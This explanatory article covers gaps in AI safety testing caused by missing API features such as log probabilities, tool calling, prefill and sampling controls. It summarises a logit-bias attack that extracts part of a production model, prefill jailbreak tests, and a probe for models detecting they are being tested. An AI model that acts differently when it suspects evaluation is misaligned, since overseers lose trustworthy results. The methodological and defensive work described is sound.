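# Coverage gaps in AI safety testing when tests require features that some models lack

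## What a safety test needs from the model it tests

AI safety tests check whether an AI model behaves dangerously, or would do so if someone misused it. Testers may ask a model for help with a crime and count how often it complies, give it control of a computer and record what it does, or search its internal workings for signs of deception. Many of these tests have a feature requirement, meaning that they run only if the model, or the service that provides it, offers a particular feature, such as a readout of the probabilities it assigns to words or a way for it to operate software. Because models differ in the features they offer, they also differ in the tests they undergo. The resulting systematic absence of results for some models on some tests is called a coverage gap.

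### Tokens, models and the services around them

The models in question are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

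p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a tester asks a yes-or-no question and only three tokens are possible, with logits of 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "Maybe". Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Sampling parameters, such as temperature, control how random the draw is. A tester who sees only one answer will probably see "No" and won't learn that "Yes" had about a one-in-four chance. To find that out, the tester has to ask many times or read the probability directly, which software usually reports as a logarithm (a log probability, or logprob).

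A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the code that applies them. NTIA's *Glossary*, a US government list of definitions, treats a model as one component of a larger system, and most testers interact only with that larger system. They send requests to an application programming interface (API), through which outside software reaches a model on its provider's machines. The provider can filter those requests, fix some settings and withhold some outputs. A product such as a chatbot app also adds standing instructions, web search and a memory of past conversations.

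A test therefore depends on how the tester reaches the model as well as on the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes Inspect, an evaluation harness, which is software that sends test items to models, collects the outputs and scores them. UK AISI's *Using Models* sorts the services that Inspect can reach into four groups: developers' own APIs, cloud companies' APIs, companies that host openly available models, and software that runs a model on the tester's own machines. Features vary between hosts. For example, Llama Stack's *Provider Compatibility Matrix*, a table from an open-source project for building AI applications, shows a tick for log probabilities under some hosts and a dash under others.

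When a model is described as having no log probabilities, this nearly always means that its API doesn't return them. Every model of this type computes logits, and the provider decides whether to share them. Tool calling, where a model requests that software run a function, differs because it depends partly on how the developer trained the model.

### The four parts of a test

UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect divides a test into a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that gets the model to respond to them, and a scorer that marks the responses. Splitting the solver in two makes it easier to trace which features a test needs from the model. The four parts are then the items in the dataset, the interface through which the model receives them, the settings under which the model runs, and the scorer.

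One of the tutorial's examples is a "capture the flag" exercise, a common measure of hacking skill. Each item is a challenge with some files, which Inspect copies into an isolated Linux machine. The interface has to let the model run shell commands and Python code and read the output. The settings allow three attempts and at most 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the model's submitted answer contains a hidden string, the flag. Almost all the features this test requires are in the interface, so a model that cannot call tools cannot take the test as written, even if it knows a lot about hacking.

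Other tests include a prefill, where the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Some models reject any conversation that ends this way, and UK AISI's *Model Providers* warns users of one access route that such requests will fail with an error. Tests can also require a setting that a model lacks. A tester cannot compare Meta's Muse Spark with step-by-step reasoning on and off, because it always reasons. Inspect ignores the request to turn reasoning off and logs a warning.

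Requirements are easiest to overlook in the scorer, since two harnesses can use similar questions but need quite different things from the model. Inspect's standard multiple-choice method has the model write the letter of its answer, which any chat model can do. Another harness, lm-evaluation-harness, scores multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from the probability that the model assigns to each option. lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend* notes that this works only on completion endpoints, which take raw text, and not on chat endpoints, which take a list of messages. To connect a new model, lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Model Backend* requires three functions: one returns the log probability of a given answer, one does the same for a whole text, and one writes new text. A chat API without log probabilities can supply only the third.

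### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers use three terms from software security to describe their access to a model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines all three. Black-box access lets a tester design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some of the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output). White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output) and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data).

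Casper and colleagues also list which techniques each level permits. Fixed sets of questions and handwritten attacks need only black-box access. Attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Attacks that follow gradients, and the study of a model's internal mechanisms, need white-box access or an arrangement that lets the tester run any process on the model but not copy it.

Papers draw the boundaries between these levels differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include fine-tuning on a tester's own data in grey-box access, whereas the earlier paper excluded it from that level. They also count as black-box some features that ordinary customers do not usually get, including a version of the model without safety training and the unedited reasoning trace, which is the text a model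 writes while working towards its answer. The term "black-box" therefore does not specify a fixed set of features. Two models may both be open to black-box testing even though only one of them accepts a prefill or calls tools.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so anyone with enough hardware to run it has white-box access. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets outsiders use the model through an API or a product. This normally gives them black-box access, sometimes with grey-box features such as log probabilities.

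### Five states of a cell

A model-test matrix shows test results, with a row for each model and a column for each test. The invented example below has four tests: a multiple-choice exam that reads log probabilities, an agent test in which the model uses tools, a probe for deception in the model's activations, and a test of the provider's filter around the model.

| Model | Exam using log probabilities | Agent test with tools | Probe of activations | Test of provider's filter |
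|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | Altered: tester reads the written answer instead | Run as designed | Feature missing | Run as designed |
| B (closed) | Feature missing | Run as designed | Feature missing | Blocked: provider suspends the tester's account |
| C (open-weight, large) | Run as designed | Altered: prompt describes the tools in plain text | Never attempted: hardware too expensive | Feature missing |
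| D (open-weight, small) | Run as designed | Feature missing | Run as designed | Feature missing |

A leaderboard made from this table would show eight scores and eight blanks, but not the reasons for the blanks. Six come from missing features, one from the provider's intervention and one from the tester's budget. Only the six are coverage gaps in the strict sense. The tester could fill the probe cell for model C with more money and might fill the filter cell for model B by talking to the provider, but cannot extract activations from an API that does not return them.

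The altered runs deserve more suspicion than the blanks, because they look like ordinary results. Some alterations are small. Anthropic's models reject a temperature setting, as do OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning is on. UK AISI has Inspect drop the setting, log a warning and continue. Other alterations change which model is being tested. Safety classifiers on Anthropic's API can decline a request to a Claude 5 model, and a tester can configure Inspect to send declined requests to a different Claude model. The score then partly reflects that other model's behaviour. DeepSeek retired the model name "deepseek-v4-flash" in September 2026 and now answers requests for it with a newer model. UK AISI points out that a tester who reran an old script would get a result for V4.1 Flash. An altered run hides a coverage gap when the tester made the change to work around a missing feature. Model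 A, for example, has an exam score in the table only because the tester gave up on log probabilities.

Cells in a results table can also hold estimates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, includes an illustrative table of evidence on several AI systems in which 13 of the 70 underlying cells hold estimated values. The survey discloses this and warns against reading the table as a ranking. A reader who saw the same numbers in a chart elsewhere would not see that warning.

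Testers need to distinguish refusals from blocked cells, which can look alike in the logs. A refusal, in which the model writes that it will not help, is a result, and often the one the test is meant to count. A cell is blocked when the provider stops the requests or shuts out the tester. For example, Meta restricts an API key after repeated violations of its content policy, and streamed requests on a restricted key then return a refusal for every prompt. A scorer that missed the restriction would report the model as perfectly safe. UK AISI advises that when every item in a run ends at the content filter, a restricted key is a more likely cause than the policy itself.

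Published results tables sometimes explain why a cell is blank. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on everyday personal tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group dinner. They ran each model in five agent programs, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions, and completed 94 of the 95 pairings. The missing one is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Hermes, whose standard configuration gave them no way to specify which company would serve the model. They print a dash in that cell and state that the model's average covers four programs, while every other average covers five. This is a very small coverage gap, and the missing feature is in the way they accessed the model, not in the model itself.

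The causes of missing scores are usually harder to recover. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gathered results for up to 46 models on nine measures, with 262 of the 414 possible scores available. Its main panel has 22 models and four agent-safety tests. Two of the tests, AgentHarm and AgentDojo, require native tool calling, a built-in, structured way for a model to request that software run a function. AgentHarm has scores for 19 models and AgentDojo for five, while the two tests without that requirement have scores for 21 and 22.

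A lack of tool calling does not explain all the blanks. AgentDojo lacks scores for 17 models, but at least 14 of those had completed AgentHarm, which also requires tool calling. Something else, perhaps cost or the researchers' priorities, must account for most of the missing AgentDojo scores. For one model, Command-R, Wang and colleagues could not determine from their records whether the model's behaviour or the routing of requests had prevented a valid AgentHarm result, so they left the cell empty. Leaderboard readers, who don't have those records, have little chance of working out why a score is missing. There is also no settled convention yet for labelling blanks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, the US standards agency NIST described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge.

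### Gaps on both sides

Closed models are one source of coverage gaps because testers usually can't access their activations, gradients or weights, and often can't get log probabilities either. Charnock and colleagues observe that a provider's safeguards can also hide the upper limit of what a model can do, which is often what a test of dangerous capabilities is meant to measure.

Open-weight models also have gaps. A tester who downloads one can read every activation but may struggle to run an agent test, because the tester has to supply what a provider's API would have included. UK AISI cautions that tool use in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running such models, often depends on the model and requires extra configuration. TransformerLens, a program for examining and manipulating activations, does not support tool calling in Inspect, so a team that wants to watch a model's internals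 while it works as an agent would have to use another program.

The other feature that models commonly lack is a provider-side filter. Google's API, for instance, lets a tester set blocking thresholds for five categories of content, including harassment and dangerous content, and so compare the model's behaviour with the filter on and off. Downloaded weights come without a filter unless whoever runs them adds one. The resulting blank affects a comparison in the same way as any other, though one could object that it isn't really a gap because a filter test doesn't apply to a model without a filter. The closed models receive a score for a safeguard and the open-weight models receive nothing, even though the finding about them is that the safeguard does not exist.

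## Tests that read token probabilities

Many tests of bias and truthfulness measure how much probability a model gives to each answer in a supplied list, instead of having the model write its own answer. These tests need log probabilities, and many commercial services withhold them or return too few to run the tests as designed.

### How likelihood scoring works

NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to the company's testing harness, describes the procedure. The harness joins the question and one candidate answer into a single text and sends it to the model. The service running the model returns a log probability for each token, given all the tokens before it. The harness ignores the log probabilities for the question and adds up those for the answer. It repeats this for each candidate and treats the one with the highest sum as the model's choice. Adding logarithms is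 equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum measures how likely the model is to write exactly that answer after the question.

Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Some testers correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose one candidate has two tokens and the other has three:

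| Candidate | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Average log | Average probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| Long | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.216 | −1.53 | −0.51 | 0.6 |

The short answer has the higher sum and the long one has the higher average, although the model and the question are the same. The last column is a geometric average because it comes from averaging the logs. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a contest on Arabic and Islamic culture, avoided the problem by listing all the options in the question and scoring only the letter of each.

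Likelihood scoring is popular because it takes little compute and requires few abilities of the model. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a candidate answer takes one pass through the model, whereas writing an answer takes one pass per token. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or keep to a format, so the method also works on base models, which have had no training as assistants.

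TruthfulQA is the best-known safety test that uses token probabilities. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, such as health and law, where people often hold false beliefs. The version called MC2 scores a model by the share of probability it gives to the true answers, so a tester can't calculate the score from the model's chosen answer alone. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests of misgendering, MISGENDERED and RUFF, that also use probabilities. Each presents a passage that makes a person's pronouns clear, leaves a blank for a pronoun, and checks which pronoun makes the whole text most probable.

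### Why a chat endpoint is not enough

In likelihood scoring, the tester puts the answer in the prompt, so the harness needs log probabilities for text that the model received. A completions endpoint can provide these through a setting called echo, which returns the prompt with a log probability for each of its tokens. NVIDIA lists logprobs and echo as requirements, along with the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which the harness uses to find where the answer starts. A chat endpoint returns only the model's new message, and any log probabilities it offers cover that message, not the prompt. A provider can therefore offer log probabilities and still not support this form of TruthfulQA.

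These tests don't exclude a model just because it is a chat model. lm-evaluation-harness can apply a model's chat template, the markers that turn a list of messages into a single text, and send the result to a completions endpoint, so the tester still gets the probabilities. This suits open-weight models because their templates are usually public and a tester can serve the models through any endpoint.

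BBQ tests for social bias by asking ambiguous questions about people in nine categories, including age, disability and religion, and checking whether the model relies on stereotypes. NVIDIA's catalogue of tasks for lm-evaluation-harness lists it twice, as "bbq_chat" and "bbq_completions", with descriptions that differ only in the endpoint. The chat version has to score what the model writes, while the completions version could do that or read token probabilities. For MMLU, the same catalogue has one version that uses a completions endpoint but has the model write a letter, and another, "mmlu_logits", that reads probabilities. A column headed "BBQ" in a results table could therefore mix scores from two different tests.

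Testers have a halfway option for chat endpoints that return the most probable alternatives for each generated token. The tester asks for a letter and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the first position. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of exercises that resist AI cheating, explains that the tester has to add together the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same answer, such as a letter with and without a space before it. The method fails if an option isn't among the alternatives the API returns.

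### Which providers return log probabilities

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts requests for log probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none"; any other setting produces an error. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers reported that with reasoning off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log probability of each token they generated. Requests for two or more alternatives per token worked on GPT-5.1 but caused server errors on the other three. A later post reports 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but a continuing error on GPT-5.4 mini. The error looks more like a fault than a policy, but testers still get no data from the failed requests.

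According to a customer's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning can be turned off in GPT-5.2 but not in its Pro, chat and Codex variants, so under OpenAI's rule those variants can't return log probabilities. These tests stop at GPT-5.4. Testers have to check each newer model, such as GPT-6 Astra, because *Create chat completion* in OpenAI's API reference says that parameter support can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

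In the widest survey, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities on request. These included every available xAI model, several from OpenAI, and open-weight families such as Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Among these 164, the number of alternatives ranged from five to 20 per token.

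Whether Anthropic, Google and Meta provide log probabilities is less certain. Chauvin and colleagues later tracked log probabilities from ten providers, none of them these three, but they didn't present the ten as a complete list. Meta's Muse Spark always reasons, so a rule like OpenAI's would make its log probabilities unavailable under every setting.

| Provider or route | Log probabilities | Alternatives per token |
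|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 series | Yes | 20 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning off | Varies by model, with errors |
| xAI (2025) | Yes | 8 |
| Azure, Fireworks AI (2025) | On some endpoints | 5 |
| Other hosts of open-weight models (2025) | On some endpoints | 20 |
| Anthropic, Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse Spark | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Open-weight model on the tester's own machine | Yes, including the prompt | All |

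Only the last row reliably meets the requirements of likelihood scoring as designed.

### Why providers restrict them

Log probabilities can give away details of a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how. Just before it produces logits, a language model holds a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden dimension. Its final layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

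z = W · g

Here g is the list of h numbers, W is the table and z is the list of logits, so every possible z is a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's early LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. If h were 2, anyone who had seen the logits for two unrelated prompts could write the logits for a third as a combination of them. An attacker can collect logits for more and more prompts and count how many are independent, and the count stops rising at h. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, this method gave an estimate of 2,047.

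Commercial APIs returned only the top few log probabilities, not full lists of logits, but they let customers add a chosen amount to the logit of any token, a setting called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the missing logits. They extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

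The restrictions have since spread. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now give one log probability per generated token and do not support logit bias. That is stricter than the five to 20 alternatives in the OpenRouter survey, so it is probably better read as a trend than as a uniform rule.

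The restrictions don't stop the leak completely either. Ellis and colleagues estimated the hidden dimensions of 32 open models using only single log probabilities, with an average error of 23%. But their method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, so providers have at least made the information expensive to get. The restrictions also hinder testers, because likelihood scoring uses the same outputs that leak a hidden dimension. None of this explains why OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning in particular.

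### Scoring written answers instead

The usual substitute for reading token probabilities is to have the model write an answer and score that. Subramonian and colleagues measured how much this substitution changes the results of misgendering tests. They built a probability-based and a written version of three existing datasets and ran both versions on six open-weight models from three families. They scored the written version by the first pronoun in the model's continuation.

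The two methods gave conflicting verdicts on 20.2% of instances, and on 24.2% of those with the pronoun "xe". The roughly 80% agreement overstates how well one method predicts the other, since two methods can agree often because the model does well on both, even if it fails on different instances under each. On MISGENDERED, the correlation between the two verdicts was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun for which it could be calculated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. A tester would therefore learn little from one method's failures about which instances fail under the other.

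Such differences also affect comparisons between models. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compared four models on how probable they found reference answers and on how much their own answers overlapped with those references. Of the small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B differed most in likelihood, but the overlap measures did not distinguish them. This evidence comes from one test set and does not concern safety, but the explanation is general. In likelihood scoring, a model predicts each token after the tester's correct text, whereas in writing an answer it continues from its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

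Scores also depend on whether a model selects a written answer from a list or writes its own. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that models are less accurate on open-ended answers. If a truthfulness score falls after a test switches from likelihood scoring to free text, the switch alone could explain the drop.

For a chatbot, the written score is arguably the better one, because users see the chatbot's text and not its probabilities. I expect most testers would accept that, and Subramonian and colleagues make a similar point about matching the method to the use. But likelihood scores for some models still can't be compared with written scores for others. The tester would have to run the written version on all of them, and the results would then no longer be comparable with those published earlier.

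### Asking the same question many times

A tester can also estimate a probability by sampling, which means sending the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer comes up. The cost follows from basic statistics. If the true probability is p and the tester draws n independent samples, the observed share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, r:

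r = √((1−p)/(p·n))

Solving for n gives the number of samples needed:

n = (1−p)/(p·r²)

| Probability of the answer | Samples for r = 0.1 | Samples for r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 3,996 |

Sampling is thus a reasonable substitute for reading token probabilities when an answer is common, but it works poorly for rare answers, which safety testers often want to find. If an answer has probability p = 0.001, a tester who draws 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of never seeing it. Measuring one such answer for each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, with r = 0.1, would take about 82 million requests.

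The formula also assumes that the API samples from the model's full distribution. One customer in the OpenAI forum thread reported that earlier GPT-5 models ran with top_p fixed at 0.98, a setting that discards the least likely tokens before sampling. If that is right, some rare answers would never appear, however many samples the tester took. Testers cannot correct this when the provider has removed control of temperature and top_p.

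Researchers sometimes choose sampling even when token probabilities are available. *Fighting Fire with Fire* used 30 calls per question for its reported detector so that the procedure would be the same for every provider. This makes the comparison fair, but it measures every model less precisely than token probabilities would. By the formula above, 30 calls give a relative standard error of about 18% for an answer with a probability of 0.5, and 55% for one with a probability of 0.1.

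### Recovering probabilities through logit bias

Testers can also use logit bias, the setting behind the 2024 attack. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a probability of 0.7, it is right about 70% of the time.

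The method needs questions with two possible answers, A and B, and a model that always outputs the more probable one. To test whether the probability of A is at least t, the tester adds −ln(t/(1−t)) to the logit of A. For t = 0.9, that means subtracting about 2.2. If the model still answers A, its original probability was at least 0.9. Repeating this with different thresholds would give a close estimate of the hidden probability, since each query can halve the remaining range and ten queries narrow it to about 0.001.

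Plaud and colleagues query the model only once per question, using different thresholds for different questions. They combine the yes-or-no results into an estimate of calibration error for the whole dataset, without learning the probability for any single question.

They tested the method on four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. With one query per question, the method was much more accurate than asking the models to state their confidence. Fully recovering the logits took four or five queries per question to do as well. Using the single queries to correct the models' overconfidence or underconfidence gave, on average, over 98% of the improvement that full access to probabilities gives.

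The saving in queries weakens the statistical guarantee. With N questions, their upper bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when the probabilities are visible. If the error shrinks at those rates, reducing it tenfold requires about 316 times as many questions, compared with about 32 times as many under full access. Safety datasets rarely contain enough questions for a 316-fold increase.

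A bigger obstacle is finding an API that still offers logit bias. Plaud and colleagues cite only OpenAI's API. mixaill76's *openai chat completions*, a set of third-party notes on that API, lists logit bias among the parameters that OpenAI's reasoning models reject. That leaves mainly OpenAI's older non-reasoning models, and the GPT-4.1 series among them already returns log probabilities. Logit bias is therefore least available as a substitute on the models that don't return them.

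### Why one log probability is not enough for a reasoning model

A reasoning model's trace differs from one run to the next. The log probability of the final answer applies only to the trace that came before it. The model's overall probability of giving an answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(trace) × P(answer | trace)

Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning traces support "No" and give "Yes" a probability of 0.01, while the other 30% support "Yes" and give it a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "Yes" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. A tester who reads one log probability after one trace will get a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99, both far from 0.30.

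The remedy is to sample many traces and average the results, but this brings back the drawbacks of repeated sampling. In this example, averaging log probabilities reduces the variance by only about 5% compared with counting the written answers, because the model's answer is nearly settled by the end of a trace. Testers therefore lose little for this purpose when OpenAI refuses to return log probabilities with reasoning on. Turning reasoning off makes log probabilities available, but they then describe a configuration that many people never use.

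Other measurements do need probabilities within a trace. *logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. At the end of every sentence in the trace, the method computes the probability that the model would continue with "The user might be testing". This probability was higher on prompts from Fortress, a safety test, than on prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and the signal was present from the start of the trace. For a given Fortress prompt, the average probability curves looked similar whether or not the model later stated its suspicion, so a tester who only read the traces would miss some of these signs. Estimating the probability by sampling is impractical because a particular five-word phrase can be very improbable at any one point. The method requires the full trace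 and the probability of words that the tester supplies, which in practice points to open-weight models.

### Graders that read probabilities

Many tests use a second model to grade the answers, and some of these need log probabilities from the grader rather than from the model under test. A grader's probabilities carry more information than the grade it writes. If a grader gives a probability of 0.6 to a harmfulness score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the expected score is 4.4, but the written grade will usually be 4.

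In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes losing a similar scorer. The developer's team had used log probabilities to judge how confident a model was in answers drawn from retrieved documents. When they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, they had to stop requesting log probabilities and look for another method. This is one customer's account of a commercial product, and it doesn't show how many safety tests depend on log probabilities.

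A feature missing from the grader is easier to deal with than one missing from the tested model, because the tester can choose a different grader. But changing graders can shift every score, even for models that haven't changed. Testers have to switch when a provider retires the grader they use. OpenAI, for example, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano. An open-weight grader avoids this problem because the tester can keep a copy and continue reading its probabilities.

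Whatever the grader, testers need to record how they obtained a confidence score. *Asking Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that stated confidence and confidence read from token probabilities both depend on the protocol. Under its checklist, researchers report which answer they scored, how they read the token probabilities and what text preceded them.

### Detecting silent changes to a model

A safety result applies to the model as it ran on the day of the test. Providers can later alter the model, compress it to save money or change the software that runs it, without changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to detect such changes cheaply.

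Their method sends the letter "x", requests one token of output and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes each request in a batch with other users' requests. The researchers therefore collect several samples in each of two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they shuffle the samples between the periods many times and count how often this produces a difference at least as large.

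The evaluation used 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding noise. The table compares the method with two alternatives that read only text. An AUC of 1 means a test perfectly separates changed from unchanged models, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| Method | Average AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
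| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer written responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the top two methods overlap, so the advantage in overall accuracy is modest. The methods differ much more clearly in cost and in sensitivity to small changes. The log probability method reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for the comparison of responses. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though all three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

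Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of changes to check against, and the providers they contacted did not confirm any specific change, although Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. A flagged change is a reason to repeat a safety test, but it doesn't establish that the model has become less safe.

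Downloadable weights therefore don't guarantee a stable service when another company hosts them. A tester who keeps a copy of the weights can rerun the original test, but the host's customers may be using something slightly different.

The survey could not assess the 77% of reachable endpoints that returned no log probabilities. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a follow-up method for those endpoints, Black-Box Border Input Tracking, which also requests one token at a time but needs only the text of the reply. Change detection may thus be one of the few uses of log probabilities with an affordable substitute.

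## Tests that depend on prompt format and sampling settings

Tests that score written answers don't need token probabilities, but they still depend on what the tester can control in the request. A tester may have to write the start of the model's answer, fix the randomness of its output, turn off its reasoning or edit earlier parts of the conversation. In 2026, several providers removed some of these controls from their newest models.

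### From messages to model input

Each message in a chat API request has a role: system for standing instructions, user for requests, or assistant for the model's replies. The chat template joins the messages into one text. Suppose a tester sends the system message "Answer in one word" and the user message "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" A typical template puts the instruction between markers that open and close the system's turn, then does the same with the question for the user's turn. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. A prefill is text that the tester places after that last marker, so the model continues it as the start of its own answer.

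Developers train each model on a particular set of markers and roles. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, and its template stops with an error if the input contains a system message. Gemma 3's template instead puts the system text at the top of the user's first message. This undermines any test of whether a model follows its operator's instructions over a user's, because both arrive as the user's words, but the test still runs and produces an ordinary-looking score.

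A company that hosts an open-weight model can also apply the wrong template. The model may then fail to stop at the end of its turn and write the user's next message. It may also refuse less reliably, because it learned to refuse in conversations with different markers. Testers who run the weights themselves can print the formatted prompt and check it, but those who use someone else's API usually can't, and may attribute the host's mistake to the model.

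### How much format changes a score

The layout of a question can change a model's score even when the template is right. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) rewrote the prompts for 53 tasks in equivalent formats that differed only in details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task varied by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The effect persisted in larger models and with more worked examples. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a test with a single fixed format can favour some models by accident.

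Those models are now several generations old, and later work attributes much of the effect to scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from scoring methods that used log-likelihoods or required exact wording, which marked correct answers wrong. With another model judging the answers, scores varied much less and the models' ranking was more consistent. This helps testers who can only score written answers. But the benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, and refusal rates could depend on format in other ways.

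### Which tests need which controls

Many testers use a prefill only to control the form of an answer. For example, if the prefill is "The correct option is", the model will probably write a letter next. Prefill robustness tests use a prefill as an attack. The tester writes the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request and measures how often the model continues to comply. These tests matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can write the start of its answers.

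Other tests need a fixed temperature. Temperature, T, divides every logit before the software turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

In the earlier example, with logits of 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "Maybe", the model's answers depend heavily on T:

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
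| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

If "Yes" is the dangerous answer, testers running the same test will measure a rate of zero at temperature 0 and about 24% at temperature 1. They choose 0 for results that others can repeat, and sometimes choose a high temperature to look for rare behaviour.

A tester who wants to know how much a dangerous ability depends on reasoning has to run the model with reasoning on and off.

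In an edited-history test, the tester replays a recorded conversation with one detail changed, such as the output of a tool or a hint that the situation is a test. If everything else is identical, any consistent change in behaviour comes from the edit. Some testers instead start a model partway through a task in which it has apparently broken a rule, and record whether it continues, stops or admits the violation.

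### How providers narrowed the controls in 2026

Anthropic removed prefill before it restricted sampling parameters. *Claude Platform* (2026), Anthropic's log of changes to its API, records in February that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefill. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens). So does Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access. Anthropic's *API versions* states that version 2026-10-21 of the API rejects all three parameters on every model.

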